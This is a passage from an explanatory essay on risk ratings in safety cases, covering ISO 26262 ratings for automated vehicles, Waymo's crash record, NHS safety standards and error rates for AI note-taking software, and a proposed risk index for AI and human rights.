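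*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the table, which gives the same results as adding the three ranks. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Half of the 36 combinations are QM and only one is D.

Adding ranks makes sense if every step represents about the same factor, as on a tenfold grid. Controllability roughly fits, since its cut-offs for the share of people who can't avoid the harm are 1% and 10%. Exposure fits less well. If "a few times a year" means three times and a driver makes two trips a day, exposure rises by a factor of about four from E2 to E3 and about 60 from E3 to E4, but each step adds one point.

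Companies rarely publish these ratings, but Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) published a full set in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. Their vehicle is a truck that follows roadworks crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways without a driver, but a person drives it to the site. One hazard on that drive is that the steering turns by itself. The team rated severity S3 because a head-on collision can kill, and exposure E4 because every job involves driving on public roads. They rated controllability C3 because, in a steering manufacturer's experience, drivers can't control a fault that turns the wheels fully. The ranks add up to 10, so the steering needs level D.

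If the truck went on public roads only about once a month, exposure would fall to E3 and the level to C. Krisper claims that going from D to C halves the development effort, though he gives no source. In the standard's recommendations for software testing, injecting faults to see how the software responds is "highly recommended" at D but only "recommended" at C. Khastgir and colleagues note that the cost of meeting higher levels pushes the industry towards lower ones, which can bias the ratings.

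A team can lower a hazard's level by changing how it counts exposure. According to Krisper, it may use either how often a situation occurs or the share of operating time it takes up. Suppose a fault could cause a fatal accident while a driver is reversing out of a parking space. Drivers do this on almost every trip, so the exposure rating by frequency is E4. But reversing might take ten seconds of a half-hour drive, about 0.6% of the time. If the team treats anything under 1% of operating time as E2, the same hazard falls from D to B.

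The right way to count depends on how the fault arises. Duration matters if the fault strikes at a random moment, because the car is unlikely to be reversing just then, but frequency matters if shifting into reverse triggers the fault. A team should therefore have to justify its choice on that basis before it knows which letter rating will result.

### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether experts agree on these ratings, using a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button, and no steering wheel or pedals. Their 12 participants came from North America and Europe, and eight were safety specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions of ISO 26262. In three groups of four, the participants rated two events, the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking when it shouldn't.

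The groups rated both events four times, in rounds of 25 minutes. The researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds but kept the same moderator at each table. After the second round, they handed out rules for severity and controllability. For example, when the pod hits a pedestrian at more than 16 km/h, the severity is S2 if the pedestrian is moving at less than 2 km/h and S3 if the pedestrian is moving faster. The groups were the same in rounds two and three, so comparing those rounds shows how the same people rated without and with the rules.

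| Round | Rules | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group thought that hitting a pedestrian called for no special requirements, while the other two wanted nearly the strictest. The participants were experienced and used the standard's own table, so their disagreement came from the ranks they entered.

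Even with the rules, all three groups still disagreed about both events in round three. Two of them had agreed about the unintended braking before they saw the rules. The paper's abstract reports a reduction in variation, and the widest gap for the collision did shrink from three levels to two.

The groups agreed completely only in round four, on the braking, and even then they reached the same letter for different reasons. Two groups rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. Level A always means that the ranks for severity, exposure and controllability add up to 7, so the third group's ranks for exposure and controllability must have added up to one less than the others'.

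The researchers wrote no rules for exposure because they were almost certain that everyone would choose E4. But for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than severity or controllability ratings. For both events, controllability ratings varied more with the rules than without them.

One likely reason is that the more precise rules depended on facts the participants didn't have. In round two, before they were given the rules, all three groups rated the collision S3. Afterwards they split between S2 and S3, a choice that under the rules depends on whether the pedestrian is standing still or walking. The groups reported making different assumptions about the pod and the hazard, and the researchers had shortened the rules for the workshop, leaving out details such as the type of collision.

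The rules might also have been wrong. The researchers told participants not to question them and left their validity for later work. In eight of the 12 situations in the controllability table, a pod travelling at under 11 km/h gets a worse rating than one at 11 to 16 km/h, for no obvious reason. Groups that followed the table perfectly would therefore have agreed on ratings that may be wrong.

Three groups are too few to say how much experts usually disagree. No group went through all four rounds without the rules, so the agreement in round four may have come from discussing the same event for the fourth time. Still, the study is good evidence that experts using the same table can give different ratings. The researchers planned to add exposure rules, worked examples and more detail about each event, which seems a sensible response.

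### No driver and no fault

Controllability is the first rating to become a problem when nobody is driving. A passenger in a pod without a steering wheel can do little except press the stop button, so most hazards to passengers would get C3. With controllability fixed at C3, only a quarter of the remaining combinations are QM, compared with half in the full table. This seems right, since there is no driver to correct mistakes.

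People outside the vehicle may still be able to get out of its way. Stolte and colleagues assessed a truck that travels at no more than 12 km/h when unmanned. They rated its failure to stop for an obstacle as QM, partly because a person could step aside. The rating is defensible for a slow truck on a hard shoulder, but it relies on the alertness of people who never agreed to supervise the vehicle.

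The same team first assigned level D to the goal of keeping the truck on the hard shoulder, which put strict requirements on its sensors, software and steering. The team then separated large steering errors from small ones and added a limit on the steering angle. It assigned level D to the limit and lowered the rating for staying on the shoulder to B, because other drivers have more time to react to a truck that drifts slowly. This resembles the accident splitting that MOD warns about, but here the lower rating depends on a real safeguard that engineers must build to the strictest level.

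Exposure is a harder problem, because the way a driverless car drives partly determines the situations it gets into. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, give the example of a fault that weakens the brakes. A human driver may not notice until they need to stop quickly. A driverless car that detects the fault can slow down and leave more room, so it rarely needs to brake hard. How often it meets a dangerous situation then depends on the design the team is rating, so the reasoning can become circular. The number of situations to consider is also virtually endless, so a team can hardly prove that its list is complete.

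The third difficulty is that a driverless car can cause an accident without malfunctioning. ISO 26262 defines hazards as arising from malfunctioning behaviour, but a camera may work exactly as specified and still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such limitations. Warg and colleagues object to this division because the pedestrian is equally hurt whether the cause is a malfunction or a limitation, and a safety case has to account for both.

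### A budget for injuries

Warg and colleagues propose starting instead with a set of limits on harm, which they call a quantitative risk norm. A developer divides outcomes into classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each. The norm can also include frightening near misses and dented bodywork, with higher limits.

The developer then sorts every possible incident into types, such as hitting a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h, and estimates how often each type leads to each outcome. For every class of outcome, the contributions from all incident types must add up to less than the limit.

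As an invented example, suppose the limit for moderate injuries is 6 per billion hours of driving. Low-speed collisions with pedestrians happen 10 times per billion hours, and 30% of them cause moderate injuries, which makes 3. Faster collisions cause another 4, so the total is 7 and the design fails. Cutting the low-speed collisions to 6 would bring the total to 5.8, and the design would pass. This calculation can't be done with ASIL letters. Under ISO 26262, thousands of software components can each meet level A for the same safety goal without anybody adding up their chances of failing.

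The limits apply whatever the cause, so a collision caused by a broken sensor counts toward the same limit as one caused by a working sensor that misses a pedestrian. The developer no longer needs a complete list of driving situations to set its safety goals, because every collision belongs to one of the types. But it still has to find the causes, since putting all collisions with pedestrians in one category doesn't reveal that the car detects them poorly at dusk.

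Warg and colleagues leave open who should set the limits and how low they should be. They accept that writing down how many people a car may kill per hour of driving may be controversial, but argue that the existing standard already does this implicitly. They also point out that a limit on total deaths isn't enough, because a car that detected children less reliably than adults could meet it even if everyone it killed was a child. Several members of the team worked for companies developing automated driving. Their paper has only illustrative numbers, so it doesn't show that a developer could prove in advance that a car meets the limits.

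### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven enough to measure some of these outcomes. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a page of crash data and methods, separates this evidence from the argument for releasing a car. Before each software release, the company checks the system against its approval guidelines. Its safety case explains how it decides that the cars are safe enough to drive without a human, and includes the methods, measures and test results. The crash data come afterwards, as a check on whether that process worked, and nobody made such a check on the Nimrod's claimed leak rate.

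By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American areas. The company compares them with human drivers on similar streets in the same places:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
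| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. The figure for all injuries is more certain. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that had already found an 80% reduction, and the result has barely changed over nearly 40 times the distance.

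Waymo made these calculations itself, using public crash reports and peer-reviewed methods, but they still involve choices. The human injury rate includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out cases such as a robotaxi stopping suddenly and making two other cars collide.

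An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American car insurers' research institute, found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

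Even this study relied on ratings, because the researchers had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that only 22% of 736 crashes across several companies' cars met that standard. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. These results largely answer critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), who object that the average human-driven car is older and less well equipped, so comparing it with Waymo may mostly show the benefits of automatic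 emergency braking. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so an independent repeat would be useful.

### What mileage can show about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had three or four deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had had none, its true rate could be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, which is the bottom of the human range. The human rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is a poor comparison for city streets.

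There has been at least one death, and a single death raises the upper limit to about 1.7, above the human range. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and was hit by another car. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault for both humans and robotaxis. The data therefore can't yet show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo doesn't report a separate reduction for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven enough miles, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

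The safer Waymo's cars are, the fewer miles it needs to show that they have a lower death rate than human drivers. If their true death rate is 80% below a human rate of 1.25 per 100 million miles, a billion miles would very probably be enough. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach a billion in under four years. If the true rate is only 20% lower, Waymo would need roughly 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference, which would take more than 50 years at the same pace.

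In the meantime, the fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence about deaths, because many deaths come from the same kinds of crash. It is weaker evidence about rare failures that don't resemble these crashes. The calculations also treat each mile as an independent trial at a constant risk, but thousands of cars run similar software, so one bad update could affect all of them at once. Each release makes miles driven on older software a little less relevant.

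The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get hardly any snow. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data listed no Waymo incidents of that kind in Phoenix, so someone had to judge the hazard serious before there was a crash rate to measure.

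## Clinical safety cases for AI note-taking in the English health service

Errors in AI note-taking are much easier to count than deaths on the road, because every consultation produces a note that a doctor can check against what people said. The software records the conversation, transcribes it and drafts the medical note. Its typical mistakes are omissions, where it leaves out something important, and hallucinations, where it adds something nobody said, such as a drug or a dose. English suppliers and hospitals rate these hazards in safety cases, and researchers have separately measured how often the mistakes happen.

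### Two standards and a named clinician

DCB0129 is the English health service's safety standard for companies that make health software. DCB0160 is the matching standard for organisations that use it, such as hospitals and GP practices. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, both date from 2009 and the current versions came out in 2018. Each organisation keeps a hazard log, writes a safety case and appoints a clinical safety officer. The officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, signs the product off as safe to use.

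NHS England, the body that leads the health service, calls the standards mandatory, but the law only requires health bodies to "have regard to" the 2018 versions. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a stricter duty to comply, which can also cover IT suppliers. NHS England says future revisions are likely to use these powers.

NHS England is revising its digital clinical safety standards. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups, all of which wanted the standards to stay mandatory and named AI among the gaps. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The next step is a report on the responses, with a proposed approach to the revision.

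### A lookup table that nearly adds up

PRSB's *Nursing Care Needs Standard Clinical Safety Case Report* (2023) prints the matrix it used under DCB0129. PRSB, the Professional Record Standards Body, writes standards for what goes into health records, so its safety case isn't about AI, but the matrix suits any health software:

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
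|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Significant** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Considerable** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Major** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Catastrophic** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A risk scored 5 is unacceptable, and the team must reduce a risk scored 4. A 3 is undesirable and is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical. A 2 is acceptable if further reduction is impractical or would cost more than it is worth, and a 1 needs no action.

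The ratings come from a lookup table, not from multiplying likelihood by severity. If both were ranked from 1 to 5, a very low chance of a catastrophe would score 5 and a medium chance of significant harm would score 6. The table instead rates the catastrophe higher, at 3, and the significant harm at 2.

Adding the ranks matches the table much more closely than multiplying them. Sums of 2 or 3 get a rating of 1, sums of 4 or 5 get 2, a sum of 6 gets 3, a sum of 8 gets 4, and sums of 9 or 10 get 5. Only a sum of 7 can get two different ratings. The table therefore avoids the worst effects of multiplying, whether or not its designers were thinking of addition.

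Its wording is less satisfactory. "Major" covers the death of one patient and "catastrophic" the deaths of several. Those labels are clear enough, but few people would guess that "considerable" is worse than "significant". "Medium" likelihood means only "possible". "Low" means the hazard could occur but "in the great majority of occasions will not", where "occasion" is undefined and could mean a sentence, a consultation or a year.

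### Other hospitals, other matrices

A hospital may also have its own matrix for its other risks. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Risk Rating Score Guide* (2023) tells staff to multiply the two scores. If a hospital reused the existing ranks for the catastrophe and the milder hazard in such a matrix, the milder hazard would score higher.

*A Review of Risk Matrices Used in Acute Hospitals in England* (Kaya, Ward and Clarkson, 2018) analysed hospitals' risk policies and found a wide variety of matrices. It concluded that the design of some could make staff more likely to rank risks in the wrong order, and that hospitals may give too little guidance on using a matrix or dealing with its known faults. *Evaluation of the formal risk assessment practice in hospitals in England* (Kaya, Ward and colleagues, 2021), a later study of 100 hospitals, found that their policies described "risk" and "risk assessment"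 in different ways.

Both studies examined documents, so they can't show whether hospitals with worse matrices make worse decisions. But differences between the matrices do make hospitals hard to compare. If forty hospitals use the same AI note-taker but rate its hazards on different scales, nobody can usefully average the ratings. Counts of wrong doses from each hospital would be much easier to combine.

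### What NHS England asks of AI note-takers

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies the standards to this software. Before using it, an organisation should:

- appoint a clinical safety officer and complete a DCB0160 safety case, a hazard log and a data protection assessment;
- obtain the supplier's DCB0129 safety case and ask for evidence on errors and omissions;
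- make sure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it;
- train its staff, audit the notes and collect monitoring data independently of the supplier.

These requirements also apply to pilots, which can last at most four months. The guidance also says that software using generative AI to summarise a consultation would probably count as a medical device, which the supplier must register with the medicines regulator.

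Suppliers on NHS England's national registry certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their entries are complete and doesn't endorse any of them. The local organisation, which could be a small GP practice, must therefore decide whether a product is accurate enough. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* promises some help during 2026 and 2027 in the form of example hazard logs and safety cases.

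### An invented dose in the hazard log

No supplier of AI note-taking software appears to publish its full hazard log. Accurx, which offers one of these products to NHS staff, provides its DCB0129 file on request. A support article by Davies, in *Accurx Scribe*, describes the product's hazards and controls but gives no ratings. Readers can still estimate the ratings by applying the official matrix to a hazard of this kind.

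Suppose the software invents a dose, and the patient takes ten times too much of a drug. One patient could die, so the severity is "major". If the team considers this "possible", it rates the likelihood as medium, and the initial rating is 3.

Some of the controls are in the software. Tandem, the company behind Accurx's AI, has added measures to reduce hallucinations and instructs the model not to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. But the main control is the clinician, who must review each note and correct any errors before saving it. A permanent warning reminds them to do this, and a pop-up appears if they try to save or copy a note they haven't edited.

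If the team thinks these controls reduce the likelihood from medium to low, the residual rating is still 3. It drops to 2 only if the team rates the likelihood "very low", which means negligible or nearly so. The rating therefore depends on how often clinicians notice a wrong dose. Davies gives no figure for this, but a support article normally wouldn't, and the full file may contain one.

The clinician's review is a plausible control, since the clinician was in the room a few minutes earlier and probably remembers the dose. But a clinician who has just read 200 correct notes may only skim the next one, and NHS England lists overreliance on the software as a risk. The pop-up warning may not help much either, because it presumably doesn't appear once the clinician has edited the note, even if they only corrected a spelling mistake and missed the dose. Omissions are probably harder to catch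 than inventions, because the clinician has to notice that something is missing.

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how a software team in Taiwan tested a tool that helps nurses write handover notes. The model sometimes gave an average body temperature that wasn't in the patient's record. The team told the model not to add values and made nurses confirm every note, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. This is a better control because it doesn't depend on a nurse noticing that a plausible number isn't in the record. A supplier could perhaps do the same with doses by copying them from the prescription.

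PRSB's safety case rates five hazards, with 36 possible causes between them, before and after controls. One hazard's rating fell from 4 to 3, and the other four stayed at 3. PRSB had no control over the remaining measures, so it passed these risks on to the software companies and care providers. Each hazard takes the rating of its worst cause, so a team could fix most of a hazard's causes without changing its rating.

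### Counting the errors

The most detailed public measurements come from Tortus AI, which sells an AI note-taker. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who all worked for the company, tested how accurately GPT-4 turns consultations into notes.

They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mostly using transcripts of mock GP consultations. Most of the experiments tried different prompts or ways of processing the transcript, and one tested notes written by clinicians. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled any disagreements. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

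| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. That is true per error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A hazard log that concentrated on hallucinations, such as invented drugs, would therefore miss most of the major errors.

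The averages also include some very bad experiments. In one, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 for a simpler prompt. Of the two best experiments, one had 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other had 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Since changing the prompt can have such a large effect, a supplier needs to measure the errors again after every update.

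Asgari and colleagues say their best results beat human doctors, whose notes contain about 1 error and 4 omissions each according to earlier research. That comparison counts only the AI's major errors but includes human errors of any severity. With minor omissions included, the two best experiments had 3.4 and 2.2 omissions per note, which is still fewer than the doctors had, but by a smaller margin. In the experiment with clinicians' own notes, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the AI and omitted less.

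Results could differ in a real surgery for several reasons. The model worked from written transcripts, so the study doesn't count errors from misheard speech. The researchers also compared prompts on the same consultations, so the best-performing prompts may suit those consultations unusually well. On the other hand, they used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

The study goes further than most in connecting its counts to a risk matrix. The researchers gave each likelihood word a percentage range, from under 1% for "very low" to over 90% for "very high", and used the same severity definitions as PRSB. TORTUS explains that the researchers assumed nobody reviews the note. This is the right assumption for an initial rating, which measures the risk before the main control is applied.

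Twenty-five notes are far too few to tell these ranges apart. A single error in 25 notes is 4%, so a hazard can be rated "very low" only if the doctors find no errors of that kind. Even then, at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 11% of notes, which is "medium" on the same scale.

Other studies are little help in estimating the likelihood. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. The reported hallucination rates ran from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches the one from Tortus AI's researchers, so a hospital that relies on it is using the most favourable figure available.

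Evidence from actual use is also beginning to appear. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed feedback from users of an AI note-taker in a large American hospital system and found that errors about medication and treatment stood out. Like the incident reports in the London antibiotic study, this feedback can reveal a hazard but not how often it occurs. In Canada, Ontario's auditor general found that the province had evaluated its AI note-takers inadequately and that some had hallucinated during testing, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026).

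### Per sentence, per note or per year

A likelihood means little until somebody says what it is the likelihood of. The 84 major hallucinations can fall into three different bands, depending on the unit. The notes average 29 sentences, and the calculation below assumes that errors are spread evenly and that a GP sees 25 patients a day:

| Unit | Chance of at least one major hallucination | Likelihood | Rating if the severity is "major" |
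|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.65% | Very low | 2 |
| One note | 17% | Medium | 3 |
| One day's notes | 99% | Very high | 5 |

Depending on how the error rate is expressed, the same errors can therefore be rated unacceptable, undesirable, or acceptable if further reduction isn't worth the cost. A supplier could get the lowest rating without inventing or hiding anything, because reporting error rates per sentence is normal in this kind of research.

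The table also exaggerates the danger, because it combines the chance of an error with the severity of a death. Most of these errors would not kill anyone, even if the doctor missed them. A careful team would rate the chance that an error gets past the doctor and then harms the patient. For a single note, that chance is probably well under 1%, so nearly every hazard would be rated "very low" and the matrix could no longer be used to distinguish between them.

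Suppose that one note in 10,000 contains an error that gets past the doctor and harms a patient. At a million notes a year, that would mean 100 harmed patients. A rate just under 1%, the top of the "very low" range, would mean almost 10,000, and a rate of one in a million would mean one, yet the likelihood is "very low" in all three cases. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), the researcher Topaz similarly says that hallucination rates of 1% to 3% sound low until one multiplies them by millions of encounters.

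Only about 180 GPs would be needed to produce a million notes in a year if each saw 25 patients a day on 220 days. Each GP would come across a harmful error about once every two years, and could reasonably think the software was reliable. Only someone who collects reports from all of them would see the 100 cases. This is a good reason for the supplier and the hospital to state the expected number of harmed patients per year as well as the rate per note.

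The rate also determines how many errors the doctor's review has to catch. In the experiment with 2 major hallucinations in 25 notes, about 8% of notes had one. To bring that below 1%, doctors would have to catch more than seven out of every eight. To bring it down to one in 10,000, they could miss only about one in 800. Some missed errors would cause no harm, so doctors could catch fewer than this and still keep harm that rare. But a team that enters "very low" after "clinician reviews the note" is making a testable claim about doctors' attention. Somebody could, for example, plant wrong doses in draft notes and count how many the doctors correct.

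Measuring a rate as low as one in 10,000 is possible but takes a large sample. If reviewers checked 30,000 signed notes against the recordings and found no harmful errors, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 10,000. Doctors in the Tortus study were paid £5 per note. At that price, having two doctors check each note would cost about £300,000, which is unrealistic for a GP practice but not for a national programme.

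Software that makes many errors may still be safer than the notes it replaces. Patient Safety Learning points out that doctors' own notes also contain omissions, and that sometimes nobody records a session at all. If handwritten and typed notes harm 150 patients in a million, software that harms 100 would be an improvement. A hazard log has no obvious place for this comparison, because it lists the risks the software creates but not the ones it removes.

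### The case for the standards

The best argument for DCB0129 and DCB0160, which has little to do with the matrix, is that they make a named clinician list what could go wrong, say what the organisation will do about it and take responsibility for the decision. On the Nimrod, by contrast, each of three organisations could assume that another had done the checking.

Concentric Health's *Clinical safety case report* is a public example of a safety case for an app that handles patients' consent to treatment. It names the company's clinical safety officer, Dr Dafydd Loughran, who has to approve every release, assess every bug report for its effect on safety and verify that each control works. The report lists 15 hazards, such as attaching a consent form to the wrong patient's record, and rates six as moderate and nine as low. Because the report is public, a patient or a rival company can read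 the list and point out missing hazards.

People who work with the standards seem to agree that they are worth having. NHS England's focus groups, which included manufacturers and care providers, concluded that no other standard could replace them. NHS England says that the health service and its suppliers now have thousands of trained safety officers, and that the standards have been "instrumental" in identifying and reducing risks, but it doesn't report any measured effect on patients.

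The hospital's own safety officer is supposed to provide a second judgement, but the supplier can do much of the writing. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* leaves a blank for the hospital's name but already contains the same counts, six moderate and nine low, and the conclusion that all the hazards are acceptable or tolerable and need no further mitigation. It includes instructions for the hospital to keep its own log and consider local factors. But depending on the installation, 10 to 12 of the hazards include controls that the hospital has to put in place, so the conclusion is written before the hospital has checked them.

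One hazard in the supplier's report is that a patient can't access their treatment information. In its place, the template lists a message failing to reach the patient. The difference may be harmless, but a hospital that only filled in the template's blanks would be signing off on a hazard list that doesn't match the supplier's.

A second judgement also depends on who makes it. The focus groups were concerned that safety officers' skills and support vary between organisations. Since 6 April 2026, the form suppliers complete for NHS buyers no longer requires the named safety officer to have taken NHS Digital's training, as HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports.

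In its 2026 consultation, NHS England asked 41 questions, including what qualifications safety officers should have, whether riskier products should face stricter requirements and whether the guidance should cover AI. None was about the matrix, but people could propose new requirements in response to one of them. A rule that every likelihood must have a unit would be easy to add.

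## A risk index number for AI and human rights

Counting how often an AI system humiliates people, discriminates against them or makes an election less fair is much harder than counting wrong doses in medical notes. In 2021 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a way to score such harms. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, received the proposal while it was preparing a treaty on AI. It later adopted a method based on the proposal but left out the score.

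### From a questionnaire to an assurance case

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), published in 2022, proposes a process with four parts. A project team first fills in a questionnaire while planning its system. The team then consults the people the system may affect, and works with them on a detailed impact assessment and a plan to reduce the harms. Finally, it builds an assurance case, which resembles a safety case but argues for goals such as fairness and accountability as well as safety.

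The first half of the questionnaire covers conditions that make harm more likely. A team with no legal basis for its system is told to stop, and one whose system could disproportionately affect vulnerable groups is advised to focus on fairness in its assurance case.

The second half has forty prompts, each describing a possible harm, such as exposing people to humiliation. The team rates how likely and how grave each harm is, and the ratings produce a "risk index number", which determines how much risk management and consultation the project needs. Unlike the depot's score of 8, this number is not meant as evidence that the system is safe.

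### Adding three ratings

The number is the sum of three scores:

| Score | Gravity | Likelihood | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | | | 1 to 10,000 |
| 1 | Moderate or minor harm | Unlikely | 10,001 to 100,000 |
| 1.5 | | | 100,001 to 1 million |
| 2 | Serious: temporary damage to dignity, autonomy or integrity | Possible | Over 1 million |
| 3 | Critical: significant and lasting damage | Likely | |
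| 4 | Catastrophic: for example death, irreversible injury or loss of liberty | Very likely | |

Gravity means the worst case. The number of people is everyone the system would affect over time, directly or indirectly, if it scaled as well as possible. The sum runs from 2.5 to 10 and falls into one of four bands:

| Number | Level | What to ask experts and stakeholders about the harm | What the project needs if this is its highest number |
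|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | Low | Do they accept that the risk is low? | Targeted measures may be enough, if experts and stakeholders confirm the low risk |
| 5.5 to 6 | Moderate | Is it tolerable, and can the team reduce it? | Full diligence, or targeted measures if consultation supports them |
| 6.5 to 7.5 | High | Is it tolerable, and can the team reduce it? | Full diligence and comprehensive engagement |
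| 8 or more | Very high | Can the team reduce it enough, or is it unacceptable? | Full diligence on every risk and comprehensive engagement |

Comprehensive engagement means sharing decisions with the people affected, for example through a citizens' jury, instead of just surveying them. A system that could affect over 100,000 people for a decade or more may also need an oversight board and a full human rights impact assessment.

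Two further rules deal with doubtful ratings. If a team rates a harm "unlikely" but its risk index number is still moderate or high, experts and stakeholders have to confirm that the likelihood is low. A check like that might have caught the "improbable" rating for the Nimrod fire. If a team answers "unsure", the harm gets no number and the team should find out more before continuing.

### A fraud detector for housing benefit

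Suppose a regional government wants a model that flags housing benefit claims as possible fraud, and officials will suspend each flagged claim until they check it. The region has 60,000 claimants, so the score for people affected is 1.

| Harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Number | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | High |
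| A family loses its home after a wrongful suspension | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Moderate |
| Claimants can't effectively challenge a suspension | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Moderate |
| A false accusation humiliates a claimant | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Low |

The highest number is 7, so the whole project needs full diligence and comprehensive engagement. The team asks claimants and discrimination experts whether the risk of bias is tolerable and how to reduce it. They might decide that officials should keep paying flagged claimants during the check, and that the team should measure wrongful flags for each ethnic group before launch. Those measurements would go into the assurance case as evidence of fairness.

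If the team had rated the bias "possible" instead of "likely", its risk index number would have been 6, and targeted measures might have been acceptable for the whole project. The team makes this choice before the main consultation, and it affects how much say claimants get.

The index is this sensitive because the moderate band contains only two values, 5.5 and 6, while one step of gravity or likelihood changes the index by a full point. Any moderate harm would become low or high if another team rated its gravity or likelihood one step differently. The experts who rated the driverless pod's collision at one stage were three levels apart, even though they had a much more concrete event to rate.

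### One scale for different rights

All forty harms share one gravity scale. Its top level includes death, loss of liberty, catastrophic harm to democratic society and any "harm to the biosphere". In the proposal's sample report, mistaking a computer system for a person gets a 6, the same as discrimination. Exposure to humiliation and losing the ability to make free decisions about one's life both get a 5. These ratings are only illustrative, but a real team could easily produce similar ties, and it isn't obvious what they would mean.

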